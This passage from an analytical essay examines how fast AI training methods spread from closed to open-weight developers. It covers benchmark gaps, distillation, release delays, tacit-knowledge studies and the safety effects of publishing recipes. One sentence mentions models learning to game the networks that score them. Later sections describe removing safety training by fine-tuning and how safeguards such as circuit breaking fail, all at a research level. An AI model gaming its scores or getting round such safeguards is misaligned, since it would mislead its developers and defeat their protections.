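CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from all the results together, using a scale on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, but CAISI estimated 800 points for V4 Pro and 999 for Opus, which gives Opus about three times the odds. The two models scored within five percentage points of each other on every maths and science test. The difference came mostly from other areas, such as a private software test on which V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 60 percent.

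Developers can train for public tests, for example by building practice tasks that closely resemble them. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks public benchmarks have become easier to overfit and that the leading American labs have a better sense of which abilities matter. How evaluators run the models may also contribute. To keep private questions secret, they often use outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and a faulty setup can lower an open-weight model's score. CAISI ran V4 Pro on processors it rented and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores as a check, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the eight-month gap it found.

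A single model can be close to the frontier in one field and far behind in another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 did much worse than leading models in hacking tests. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

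Because these estimates depend on so many choices, small changes between them mean little. Epoch AI's increase from three months to four doesn't show that the gap widened, because the calculation changed and four months is well inside the earlier interval. Extrapolating is even riskier. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

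### Why a gap in scores is not a lag in know-how

Closed companies mostly keep their training methods private, so even if every open-weight developer mastered every new report within a day, the gap between open and closed models might hardly change.

Abilities can also spread without any report. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete hacking tools on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described similar abilities in Z.ai's open-weight model, although Z.ai had no published recipe for Mythos to follow.

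Comparing open-weight developers with one another would be a fairer test of the within-weeks claim, and Raschka's dates allow a rough comparison. A closed model first reached Kimi K3's score on 23 April 2026 and Ergo's on 9 June, so Ergo scores higher. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, 127 days after Moonshot published K3's weights and report. Amazon therefore passed K3 on this index within about four months, and other developers may have done so sooner. But the scores don't show whether Amazon used Moonshot's report.

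**Closed developers hold models back before release.** OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also estimate 114 days between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Fable 5, on the assumption that training ended in mid-February 2026. If the measured gap is $G$, and the leader and follower wait $h_L$ and $h_F$ days between finishing a model and releasing it, then

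$$\text{gap between the ends of training} = G + h_L - h_F.$$

Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after Fable 5 came out. If Amazon waited 30 days before releasing Ergo, the gap in training was $175 + 114 - 30 = 259$ days, or eight and a half months. Measuring by release dates may therefore make open-weight developers look much closer to closed developers than they are. The most capable closed models may also never be released to the public.

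**Distillation transfers a model's abilities without revealing how it was trained.** A developer can start distilling a closed model as soon as it is available through an API, and needs surprisingly little data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model, while MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation against Moonshot, and the publication sees K3's weak hacking results as support for his claim.

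That inference has some logic. Public versions of closed models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a developer that relied on their answers would have few good examples of hacking to learn from. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into training K3 to hack, which would give the same result.

Lambert wrote in February 2026 that constant distillation probably explained much of the catch-up but was becoming less relevant as developers relied more on RL. A follower needs its own tasks, machines and training runs for RL, so distillation is unlikely to fully explain recent open-weight models, though it may well have shortened the gap by weeks or months.

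**A shortage of compute has the opposite effect.** The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A Chinese developer could know exactly how to build a leading model and still have to train a smaller one or wait for processors. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to subtract them from the gap and estimate how much of it comes from differences in know-how.

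### Where a follower's months go

Suppose a developer publishes a new technique and another developer starts work on it the same day. The second developer has to learn and code the technique, test it on small models, train a large model with it, and then evaluate and release the result:

$$L = t_{\text{learn}} + t_{\text{test}} + t_{\text{train}} + t_{\text{release}}.$$

The table shows two cases. The three-month run length in the first comes from an Epoch AI illustration, and the other numbers are rough assumptions.

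| Step | New architecture | New RL method for an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and coding | 10 days | 10 days |
| Small-scale tests | 45 days | 15 days |
| Main training run | 90 days | 20 days |
| Remaining training, evaluation and release | 45 days | 30 days |
| Total | 190 days | 75 days |

For the new architecture, reading and coding take up only 5 percent of the time between the report and the model's release. Even if the team did both instantly, its model would come out 180 days after the report. This is how GSPO could reach shared software in three days while techniques such as Muon and KDA took nine or ten months to appear in another developer's large model.

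The wait is longer if the follower is already training another model. If it had started a three-month run on the day the report came out, it could read and test during that run, but the next run would begin on day 90 instead of day 55, and the total wait would rise to 225 days.

Even with a good report, developers still need to do a lot of testing. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could copy working recipes. Some of the experiments are presumably for the companies' own ideas, but Moonshot also tested DeepSeek's design before building Kimi K2, which shows that borrowed ideas need testing too.

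Post-training an existing model is faster. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3. Moonshot launched the two as services 99 days apart. That is 24 days longer than the 75 days in the table, but Moonshot changed part of the attention design as well as the training.

Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average in the current era, so a follower that needs 190 days to catch up would see three or four new models come out before its own.

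Open-weight developers could hardly stay three or four months behind if they started each new model only after seeing a closed one. K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 52 days after a closed model first reached that score, which is too short a time to learn a new architecture, test it and pretrain a model with it. Moonshot must already have been working on most of the improvements, though it could have used Fable 5.1's answers late in training. A short gap is therefore stronger evidence of developers working on the same problems in parallel than of know-how spreading quickly.

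### Copying in both directions

Published know-how might still help developers with little compute catch up, since they can use discoveries without paying for all the research. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Writing for Epoch AI in April 2026, Anson Ho examined whether smaller developers could make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs.

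Any of these can narrow the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one. Ho doubts that copying does. Large labs also read the academic literature, and they can copy an open-weight developer's methods more easily than that developer can copy theirs. Researchers also move in both directions between large labs and open-weight developers, taking what they know with them.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let $C$ be a developer's compute and $e$ the efficiency of its recipe, so that $eC$ is its effective compute. The leader's advantage over the follower is

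$$R = \frac{e_L C_L}{e_F C_F}.$$

Suppose the leader has ten times the compute and both recipes start with an efficiency of 1, so $R = 10$. If the follower then finds a 2.5-fold improvement, the size Moonshot reported for K3 over K2, $R$ falls to $10 / 2.5 = 4$. If the follower publishes the method and the leader adopts it, $R$ returns to $(2.5 \times 10)/(2.5 \times 1) = 10$. Both now train better models with the same hardware, but the follower has lost its relative gain.

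This assumes that the leader didn't already have an equivalent improvement, but nobody outside the closed companies knows how efficient their recipes are. If the leader's recipe was already 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, its real advantage was 25-fold before K3 and tenfold afterwards. The leader would then gain nothing from Moonshot's report, and the follower would keep its improvement.

Ho also doubts that smaller developers will consistently invent better methods than the leaders. A shortage of compute encourages efficient designs, such as DeepSeek's MLA, and makes risky ideas easier to try. But testing an idea at large scale takes a lot of compute, and some improvements become more valuable as models grow. The richer labs also pay more, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

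Distillation looks more promising to Ho because a follower gains much more from a stronger model's answers than the leader gains from a weaker one's. Ho guesses that it might make a follower's compute go several times as far. A threefold gain would reduce a tenfold compute disadvantage to about 3.3-fold. The leader couldn't cancel that gain just by copying the method, but it could stop selling access to its best model. Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference, but calls the evidence limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that would let them.

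The measured gap is surprisingly small for such a large difference in compute. If ability depended only on effective compute, and the leader's effective compute grew by a factor of $g$ every year, a follower $L$ months behind would have a disadvantage of

$$R = g^{L/12}.$$

For a tenfold disadvantage to produce a lag of only four months, $g$ would have to be $10^{3}$, meaning that the leader's effective compute grew a thousandfold every year. That is implausible, so something must offset much of the disadvantage. Followers may have better recipes than Ho expects, or they may benefit from distillation, training for the tests and closed developers' delays. The gap in training compute may also be smaller than the gap in total budgets, because closed companies use much of their compute to serve customers.

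Nathan Lambert's article on Kimi K3 for Interconnects makes the strongest case for the followers' own abilities. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, although its developer, Moonshot, had far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. In February, Lambert had called a gap of six to nine months the most likely outcome, but in this article he put it at perhaps three to five. He thinks distillation from closed models contributed "at most to a relatively small degree" and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms, architecture and training tasks.

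K3.1 Pro came closer still. Willison reports that it scored 55 on the same index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored 53. By 3 December, however, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's scale, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro.

These results make it harder to argue that a developer with much less compute must fall far behind, but they don't show that it can take the lead, which Ho considers unlikely. Lambert also suggests that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next major advance, which would explain how Moonshot could get so close without overtaking. A model with higher scores isn't necessarily more useful, either. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their selection of tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

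Lambert's judgement that distillation played a small part is based on K3's quality and on visits to Chinese labs, including a meeting with some of Moonshot's team. Lambert had no access to Moonshot's training data. If the accusations against Moonshot are right, some of K3's ability came from the closed models it competes with, which would make K3 weaker evidence against Ho.

It is also too early to see how much the leaders have gained from K3. On the 190-day timetable, a closed developer that first learned of an architectural change from Moonshot's report on 27 July 2026 would release a model using that change in early February 2027. Even then, the company may not disclose enough for outsiders to tell how much it gained.

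## Surveys, expert estimates and the older study of know-how

Code histories and model reports can't show how quickly OpenAI's or Anthropic's unpublished methods spread. People with inside contacts can at least estimate how far ahead an insider is. Economists and sociologists have also studied how know-how spread in older industries. Rivals in those industries generally learned how a new product worked within about a year, but could take far longer to use that knowledge.

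### An insider's head start

*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026) compares access to a company's private information with early knowledge of what outsiders will learn later. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, outside the big companies, guesses that seeing what employees at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic normally see would be as helpful for making AI go well as learning now everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now. Company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, but this was an informal check, and he would like someone to run a proper survey.

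Shlegeris is better informed than most outsiders. He talks to company researchers all the time, and some of them tell him things that look like leaks of important secrets. Someone who reads only published reports would presumably learn more from a job inside a company than he would. They would still mostly learn that one company's secrets, since employees also have to wait for news of their competitors.

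Shlegeris considers algorithms and architecture the least important kind of insider knowledge, behind safety practices and the abilities of unreleased models. He doubts that the companies have many secrets about algorithms or architecture, because open-weight models aren't far behind despite less compute and worse data. He lists only three past cases where such secrets mattered for safety. The first was the Chinchilla scaling laws, which give the best balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these before DeepMind published them. The second was that scaling up RL on agent tasks would not be enough for massive gains in ability. The third was RL on chains of reasoning, the method behind o1, which OpenAI had been working on since at least November 2023. DeepSeek matched o1 about 14 months after that date and four months after o1's release.

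The argument from the small gap has a weakness, which Shlegeris acknowledges in a footnote. Open-weight developers probably relied heavily on distillation, so their algorithms may be further behind than their models. Suppose a leader has $c$ times a follower's compute, distillation makes the follower's compute go $d$ times as far, and the leader's overall advantage in effective compute is $R$. The ratio of the two recipes' efficiencies is then

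$$\frac{e_L}{e_F} = \frac{R\,d}{c}.$$

With $R = 5$ and $c = 10$, the ratio is 0.5 if distillation has no effect, so the follower has the better recipe. If distillation triples the value of the follower's compute, the ratio is 1.5 and the leader has the better recipe. A small gap in ability is therefore compatible with either conclusion, though these numbers are only illustrative.

The 2.5-month estimate also reflects how useful inside information is to a safety researcher rather than to a rival developer. Shlegeris thinks that no publicly known architecture change since GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model of 2018, is important for understanding AI alignment. By that standard, early knowledge of MLA or KDA would be almost useless, although it could save a competitor months of work. He most wants to know how companies train their models to be safe and whether their staff would make good decisions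 under pressure, which would probably help a competitor less. His estimate therefore can't be used for how long training methods take to reach other developers.

### A year to leak out

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how fast industrial technology leaks, using data from 100 American firms in thirteen manufacturing industries. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how the finished product or process worked within about a year.

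A technical report eliminates that year's delay for the information it contains. The recipient still has to build something with the information, a step Mansfield also measured. *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes data on 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators needed about 70 percent of the innovator's time and 65 percent of the cost. But for about half the products, the imitator took either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that patents don't disclose.

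Patents make information public, as technical reports do, but they also restrict its use, which most reports don't. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 30 percent for prescription drugs, 10 percent for chemicals and 7 percent for electronics and machinery. For two unpatented products, however, they expected that a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster by forcing them to reveal something they could keep secret.

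Widespread use took longer still. In coal, steel, railways and brewing, an important technique generally took more than ten years to spread from its first commercial use to every major American firm. AI developers move much faster, but GSPO followed the same order. Other developers coded it within days and reported using it in a large model only months later.

Unpublished know-how can spread through personal contact. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. Ten of the firms routinely traded know-how about their processes, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free. When asked for help, engineers withheld anything vital to their firm and shared what was merely useful, usually with people who could return the favour. One firm earned an extra $140 a ton for several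 years because it was the only minimill that could roll a particular shape. It lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting.

Cohen and Walsh (2000) found in *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity* that more information flowing between rivals led American manufacturing firms to spend a larger share of their sales on research. They analysed a 1994 survey of 1,489 research units and measured the flow of information in each industry by the share of units that had started new projects because of something they learned from a rival.

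All these surveys depend on respondents knowing what happened. A firm can date its own decisions, but it has to guess when its rivals found out. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about RL on chains of reasoning. People also forget where their ideas came from. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, repeats a physicist's remark that many colleagues forget within six months who suggested an idea to them. An engineer at Moonshot could probably say when the team first tested MLA, but could only guess how long it would have taken to find something equally good without DeepSeek's report.

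### Seven laboratories and a laser

Collins, a sociologist, had a deeper objection to questionnaires, that people can't report knowledge they don't realise they have. For instance, someone who can solve equations knows that $x$ means the same in chalk as in print, but no teacher ever spelled this out. Collins argued that all science depends partly on such tacit knowledge, and he studied a group of physicists to show how it spreads.

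The physicists were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Such a laser needs an even electrical discharge through the gas, but at normal air pressure the discharge tends to collapse into a single arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem in 1968 by sending very short pulses across the gas, and announced its "TEA laser" in 1970, after two years of military secrecy. The device was fairly small and inexpensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

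In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Several people he spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with access to unpublished papers and internal reports. The laboratories learned through visits, phone calls and staff exchanges with others that already had a working laser. Of the twelve links Collins traced between laboratories, four involved someone moving to the other laboratory for an extended period. Both attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser failed.

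Some of the omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory said a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Several British laboratories saw each other as competitors, and one scientist admitted answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing more.

In other cases, the builders didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, an electrical property that people then considered insignificant. A visiting Canadian scientist recognised its importance only because of previous experience. Another group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but gave up when it could not get the copy to run.

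Laboratories could also lose time and money by treating an unimportant detail as essential. For one version of the laser, the original builders supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked. Collins thinks a conversation between the two British laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

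Collins himself says he chose a case that suited his argument. The field was new and experimental, so the physicists had not picked up the necessary skills during their training. Written accounts also improved. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to build a laser from it, though it first phoned the authors to check the measurements. Not everyone needed to be taught everything, either. One British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version.

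A later case suggests that the delay can be much longer. Russian physicists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, but Western laboratories did not manage to repeat the measurements until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. But the two sides also distrusted each other, and a 2014 Nature editorial on the dispute, *A little knowledge*, calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot".

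### How far the laser comparison holds for AI training

Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, treat bodily skill, such as the manual skill needed to build a laser, as one of the main kinds of tacit knowledge in science, but training a model requires little of it. A developer can also copy code exactly and inspect every number in a released model, far more than a visitor to a laser laboratory could do.

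Pan's code histories show that written descriptions are often enough for the coding itself. Outsiders could not have added so many RL methods to shared frameworks if AI training were as hard to learn from documents as building lasers.

But running the same code doesn't guarantee the same result. Another developer usually has different data, processors and supporting software. In RL, even within one team, the program that generates the model's outputs and the one that trains the model can produce different results.

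Developers also need judgement about which problems are serious and which parts of a recipe they can skip. A report may not supply this even if it describes every component correctly. Open-Reasoner-Zero did without DeepSeek's formatting reward, which turned out to be unnecessary, at least for that model, just as precisely machined electrodes had been. Developers can also miss a serious problem. When Qwen tried to remove position encoding, the failure appeared so late that an engineer who had never seen one like it would have had no reason to stop.

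Reports also leave out knowledge that isn't tacit. DeepSeek could add its clipping limit to the revised R1 report because the team already knew it mattered, whereas the laser builders could not have written down a detail whose importance they hadn't noticed.

Teams can sometimes recover missing knowledge without personal contact. *Replication after Collins*, a study of researchers repeating psychology experiments, observes that replication makes people reflect on tacit knowledge and on what counts as the same experiment. The DAPO team did something similar when it tried to work out what the R1 report had left out. A conversation with someone at DeepSeek might have saved most of that work, but unlike the physicists, the team could manage without one because it had a published score to aim for and enough compute to keep testing.

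### What AI coding agents could speed up

AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, should make it faster to turn a published description into working code. Kimi K3 wrote two demonstration repositories for its own release, which weakly supports this but is little evidence of how well an agent can rebuild another developer's method from a report.

An agent can save little time on a simple method like GSPO, because the first framework added it in three days. It could save more on missing systems software, such as the backward kernel for KDA that Moonshot did not release. An engineer can automatically check a kernel's output against that of a slower, trusted version, so the task is well suited to an agent that can try many solutions.

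Agents could also run small experiments, but they would still have to wait for the large ones. In the earlier example, a developer needed 190 days to release a model with a new architecture, including 10 days for reading and coding and 45 for small-scale tests. If agents cut the first step to one day and halved the second, the total would fall to just under 160 days. For a new RL method applied to an existing model, the same speedups would reduce the total from 75 days to just under 60. To bring either total down to a few weeks, developers would also have to shorten the main training run and the evaluation after it.

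## What publishing the full recipe with the weights means for safety

If a technical report saves other developers weeks or months of work, it also brings forward any harm that their models do. But open-weight developers usually publish the report along with the weights, and people can misuse the weights without ever reading the report. Only the additional harm counts against the recipe. If $H$ is the expected harm from a release, then

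$$\text{marginal risk of the recipe} = H(\text{weights and recipe}) - H(\text{weights}).$$

Most public debate is about harm from the weights. For example, the newsletter article *On Kimi K3*, written before Moonshot released the weights, gives about a 10 percent chance that people will regret the release and about a 2 percent chance that it was a rather serious mistake. These guesses are mainly about what people might do with K3 itself. The recipe does its harm through later models, so no test of K3 can measure that harm.

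### The case for concern

A recipe stays useful long after its model is out of date. DeepSeek has replaced DeepSeek-V2 with newer models, but Moonshot used V2's attention compression in K3, two years after DeepSeek published it. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* also traces K3's split between shared and routed experts to DeepSeek's research.

A well-funded developer can use the recipe to train a stronger model than the original. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for a training run at

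$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters active for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to about $10^{25}$ operations. If a chip does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $13 million. With a recipe 2.5 times as efficient, the gain Moonshot reported for K3 over K2, an equally good model would cost about $5 million. Both figures leave out staff, failed runs and experiments, which can cost more than the final run. Still, every published efficiency gain puts a given level of ability within reach of more organisations.

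A developer can't recall the weights or the recipe once they are published, but the recipe is even harder to contain. Hosting companies can stop serving a model, and running one of K3's size takes a room full of processors. But engineers who have read how Quantile Balancing works can use it without any further help from Moonshot.

Developers who train a new model from the recipe can also leave out its safety measures, including safety training. Someone who instead wants the released model to help with attacks may first have to undo that training.

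Publication may also speed up the whole field, since closed developers read the reports too. *On Kimi K3* argues that open releases let everyone build on each other's work and help others catch up. But its author agrees with Dean Ball, formerly at the White House and now at OpenAI, that open-weight models probably slow the frontier overall by reducing the profits from innovation. Lambert makes the same economic argument in Interconnects and welcomes the extra time. That argument depends on the weights being released, because businesses can't switch to a cheap open model without them. A recipe published alone would take few customers from OpenAI or Anthropic, so little would offset the technical speed-up.

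How much faster progress matters depends on who speeds up. Lambert calls the lead of closed models a natural buffer, because defenders can study a dangerous ability while companies still control access to it. Suppose closed developers reach such an ability $B$ months before open-weight developers, and a published recipe brings the two dates forward by $a_C$ and $a_O$ months. The buffer becomes

$$B' = B + a_C - a_O.$$

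If open-weight developers gain two months and closed developers gain nothing, a four-month buffer shrinks to two. If both gain two months, the buffer stays the same, but the ability still arrives two months sooner, so hospitals and power companies have two months less to prepare.

Each of these steps is plausible, but their total effect could be small. Reading the R1 report probably saved a strong lab only weeks or months, and weaker teams that saved more time were much further from building a dangerous model.

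### Is the description more important than the code or the weights?

In the 2022 case studies of GPT-3-like models, Cottier concluded that publishing implementation details, such as the architecture and training settings, had done more for diffusion than publishing code, data or weights. He made these estimates:

| What a developer publishes | Estimated effect | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
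| All of GPT-3's training settings | Saves 8 percent of the compute cost of replicating it, or $440,000 | 1 to 20 percent |
| The same settings, for GPT-NeoX-20B | Saved EleutherAI two weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code, had OpenAI released it | Would have saved EleutherAI two months | 1 to 6 months |
| The same code, for OPT-175B | Would have saved Meta two weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to process them | Would have saved EleutherAI four weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
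| The weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM, a similar open model | Speeds up progress on applications by half a month | 0 to 2 months |

Cottier's conclusion rests on what developers had actually published, even though EleutherAI would have gained four times as much from the code as from the settings. Developers almost always described their settings, and did so promptly. They never released the training code for five of the nine models for which he recorded this, and when code or weights did come out, it was often too late to help a leading lab. Cottier was 90 percent confident that code released after such a delay would speed up the top developers' later models by no more than a month. He therefore thought it more important to change what top developers disclosed about new advances than to stop others from releasing old models.

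Developers still reuse published details heavily. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, three of which copy the depth, width and attention-head counts of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The two largest use the mixture-of-experts design that DeepSeek published nearly three years earlier. *DeepSeek-V4* cites both Jordan's group and Moonshot's 2025 paper for the Muon optimiser, so DeepSeek probably learned from Moonshot's version rather than arriving at the same rule independently.

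Cottier's low ranking of weights is out of date. In 2022, the public got weights about two years after GPT-3, when the leading developers already had better models. Now strong open-weight models come out within months of the closed ones they match, and other developers use them as teachers or starting points, as Light-R1 and Skywork-OR1 did. The categories in the ranking have also become harder to separate. A configuration file typically reveals details like the Qwen3 dimensions in *K2-Horizon*, so Alibaba would have disclosed them by releasing the weights even without a report.

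Implementation details probably still matter most to a developer designing a new large model, but anyone who only wants an existing model's abilities now gets far more from the weights than from those details.

### Who needs the weights and who needs the recipe

An individual can do almost nothing harmful with a recipe alone. One programmer has published a from-scratch implementation of Kimi K3 based on Moonshot's report, and its parameter count matches the original to within 0.1 percent. The same code can run a 20-million-parameter model on a laptop, but that model is less than a hundred-thousandth of K3's size, and the project doesn't attempt training on a cluster. To do harm with a model, an individual needs the trained weights and, for one as big as K3, probably also a company to host them.

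A criminal group, too, needs the weights more than the recipe. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 completed all 32 steps of their simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so this does not prove that K3 could break into a well-run company. A group with enough money might also want the post-training part of a recipe, to make a downloaded model better at a particular kind of attack. DeepSeek's final RL runs for R1 cost only $294,000, although few groups have people who could repeat them. But the main RL methods are already in public training software, so withholding one more report would hardly slow such a group.

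A company that trains its own models needs the recipe more than the weights, because it can't build the next generation from weights alone. The weights still help, since the company can train its models on the released model's outputs and use the released model for engineering work. Moonshot had K3 optimise the program behind DeepSeek's sparse attention, and K3 cut the program's running time by 55 percent. Companies rarely want to cause harm, so the danger is that one of them trains a more capable model than the original developer's and releases it with weaker safeguards.

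A state whose companies already train frontier models gains little from either the weights or the recipe. The recipe is most useful to a state that has bought thousands of processors but has few people with experience of large training runs. Even there it mainly saves time, because the state could instead pay for more failed attempts. Cottier valued a top lab's know-how and hardware access at roughly $8 million in compute for a GPT-3 replication, which a government could easily afford. A state that wants to use an AI system for hacking immediately, and has none of its own, would need the weights.

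The strongest argument against worrying about publishing recipes is that most people who might misuse a model could never follow its recipe. This argument doesn't apply to companies and states, which can afford a frontier training run and could do more damage if something went wrong.

### What a public recipe offers safety researchers

Outsiders can study a model's behaviour from its weights, but to find out where the behaviour came from, they need to know how the developer trained it. For example, DeepSeek warned that models learn to exploit a neural network that scores their reasoning, and nobody could have learned of that experience from R1's weights. Such exploitation is a safety problem as well as a practical one, because a model that games its scores may learn to look good instead of doing what its developers want.

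Wider access also limits how much power a few companies have. Lambert thinks any single company would very likely struggle to control such an important technology safely, and he would like more people to have a say in how it develops. Weights give businesses and governments an alternative supplier, but only while someone keeps releasing new ones. If Moonshot stopped releasing models, those with only K3's weights would be left with an ageing model, while a developer that understood the recipe could continue the work.

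Publication can spread safety methods just as it spreads other methods, and some safety methods require control over the whole training process. The clearest example is a 2025 experiment that changed one part of a pretraining recipe.

### The data-filtering experiments

Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, so people with the weights can often bring it back with a little further training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether they could keep a model from learning that knowledge in the first place.

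They used biology as the test case and built a filter with two stages:

1. A simple program searches every training document for terms on a list of blocked words. The team generated the list with a language model from 24,453 scientific papers on sensitive biology. About 92 percent of pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that really are about the dangerous topics. The team had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples.

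The classifier used less than 1 percent of the compute needed to train the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For another, the team filtered the data with the blocked-word list alone, which removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 percent of those in a shorter final phase. A third used the same strict filter for pretraining but both filtering stages in the final phase, which removed only 5 percent of that phase's documents.

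O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, so they kept only 868 questions that other models couldn't answer correctly from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the four options together. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge or common sense.

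The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant text. The models substantially resisted this training, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best of these earlier safeguards, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing material.

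The protection has clear gaps. A filtered model could still answer a question if the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, since models trained without toxic text in other studies could still produce it. The models were also small and not competitive with other open models of their size, so it is uncertain whether the result holds at the scale of K3.

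O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but withheld the documents they had removed. Publishing the method doesn't put the knowledge back into the weights, so the models remain largely protected against anyone who can only modify a finished model. Such a person needs good data on the missing topics, and the researchers think getting it could become the main obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. A detailed filter might help somewhat, because a program that recognises dangerous documents can also be used to find them.

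Against a developer that can pretrain its own model, filtering offers no protection at all. The developer follows the recipe and skips the filter. Compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, starting again would take about

$$\frac{550 \text{ billion}}{305 \text{ million}} \approx 1{,}800$$

times as much compute as the attack the researchers tried. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with its 33 trillion training tokens, the ratio would be over 100,000. This is a huge barrier for a criminal group and a modest one for a company or state that was going to train a model anyway. Each published efficiency gain lowers it a little further.

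The experiment also shows that open recipes help safety research. O'Brien and colleagues needed a public architecture, a public dataset and donated processors to train models that differed only in the filter. They could not have run that comparison with K3, because Moonshot has not released its training data.

### Safety in the Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 and gpt-oss releases

The developers of recent open-weight models have published much more about how to make them capable than about how to make them safe.

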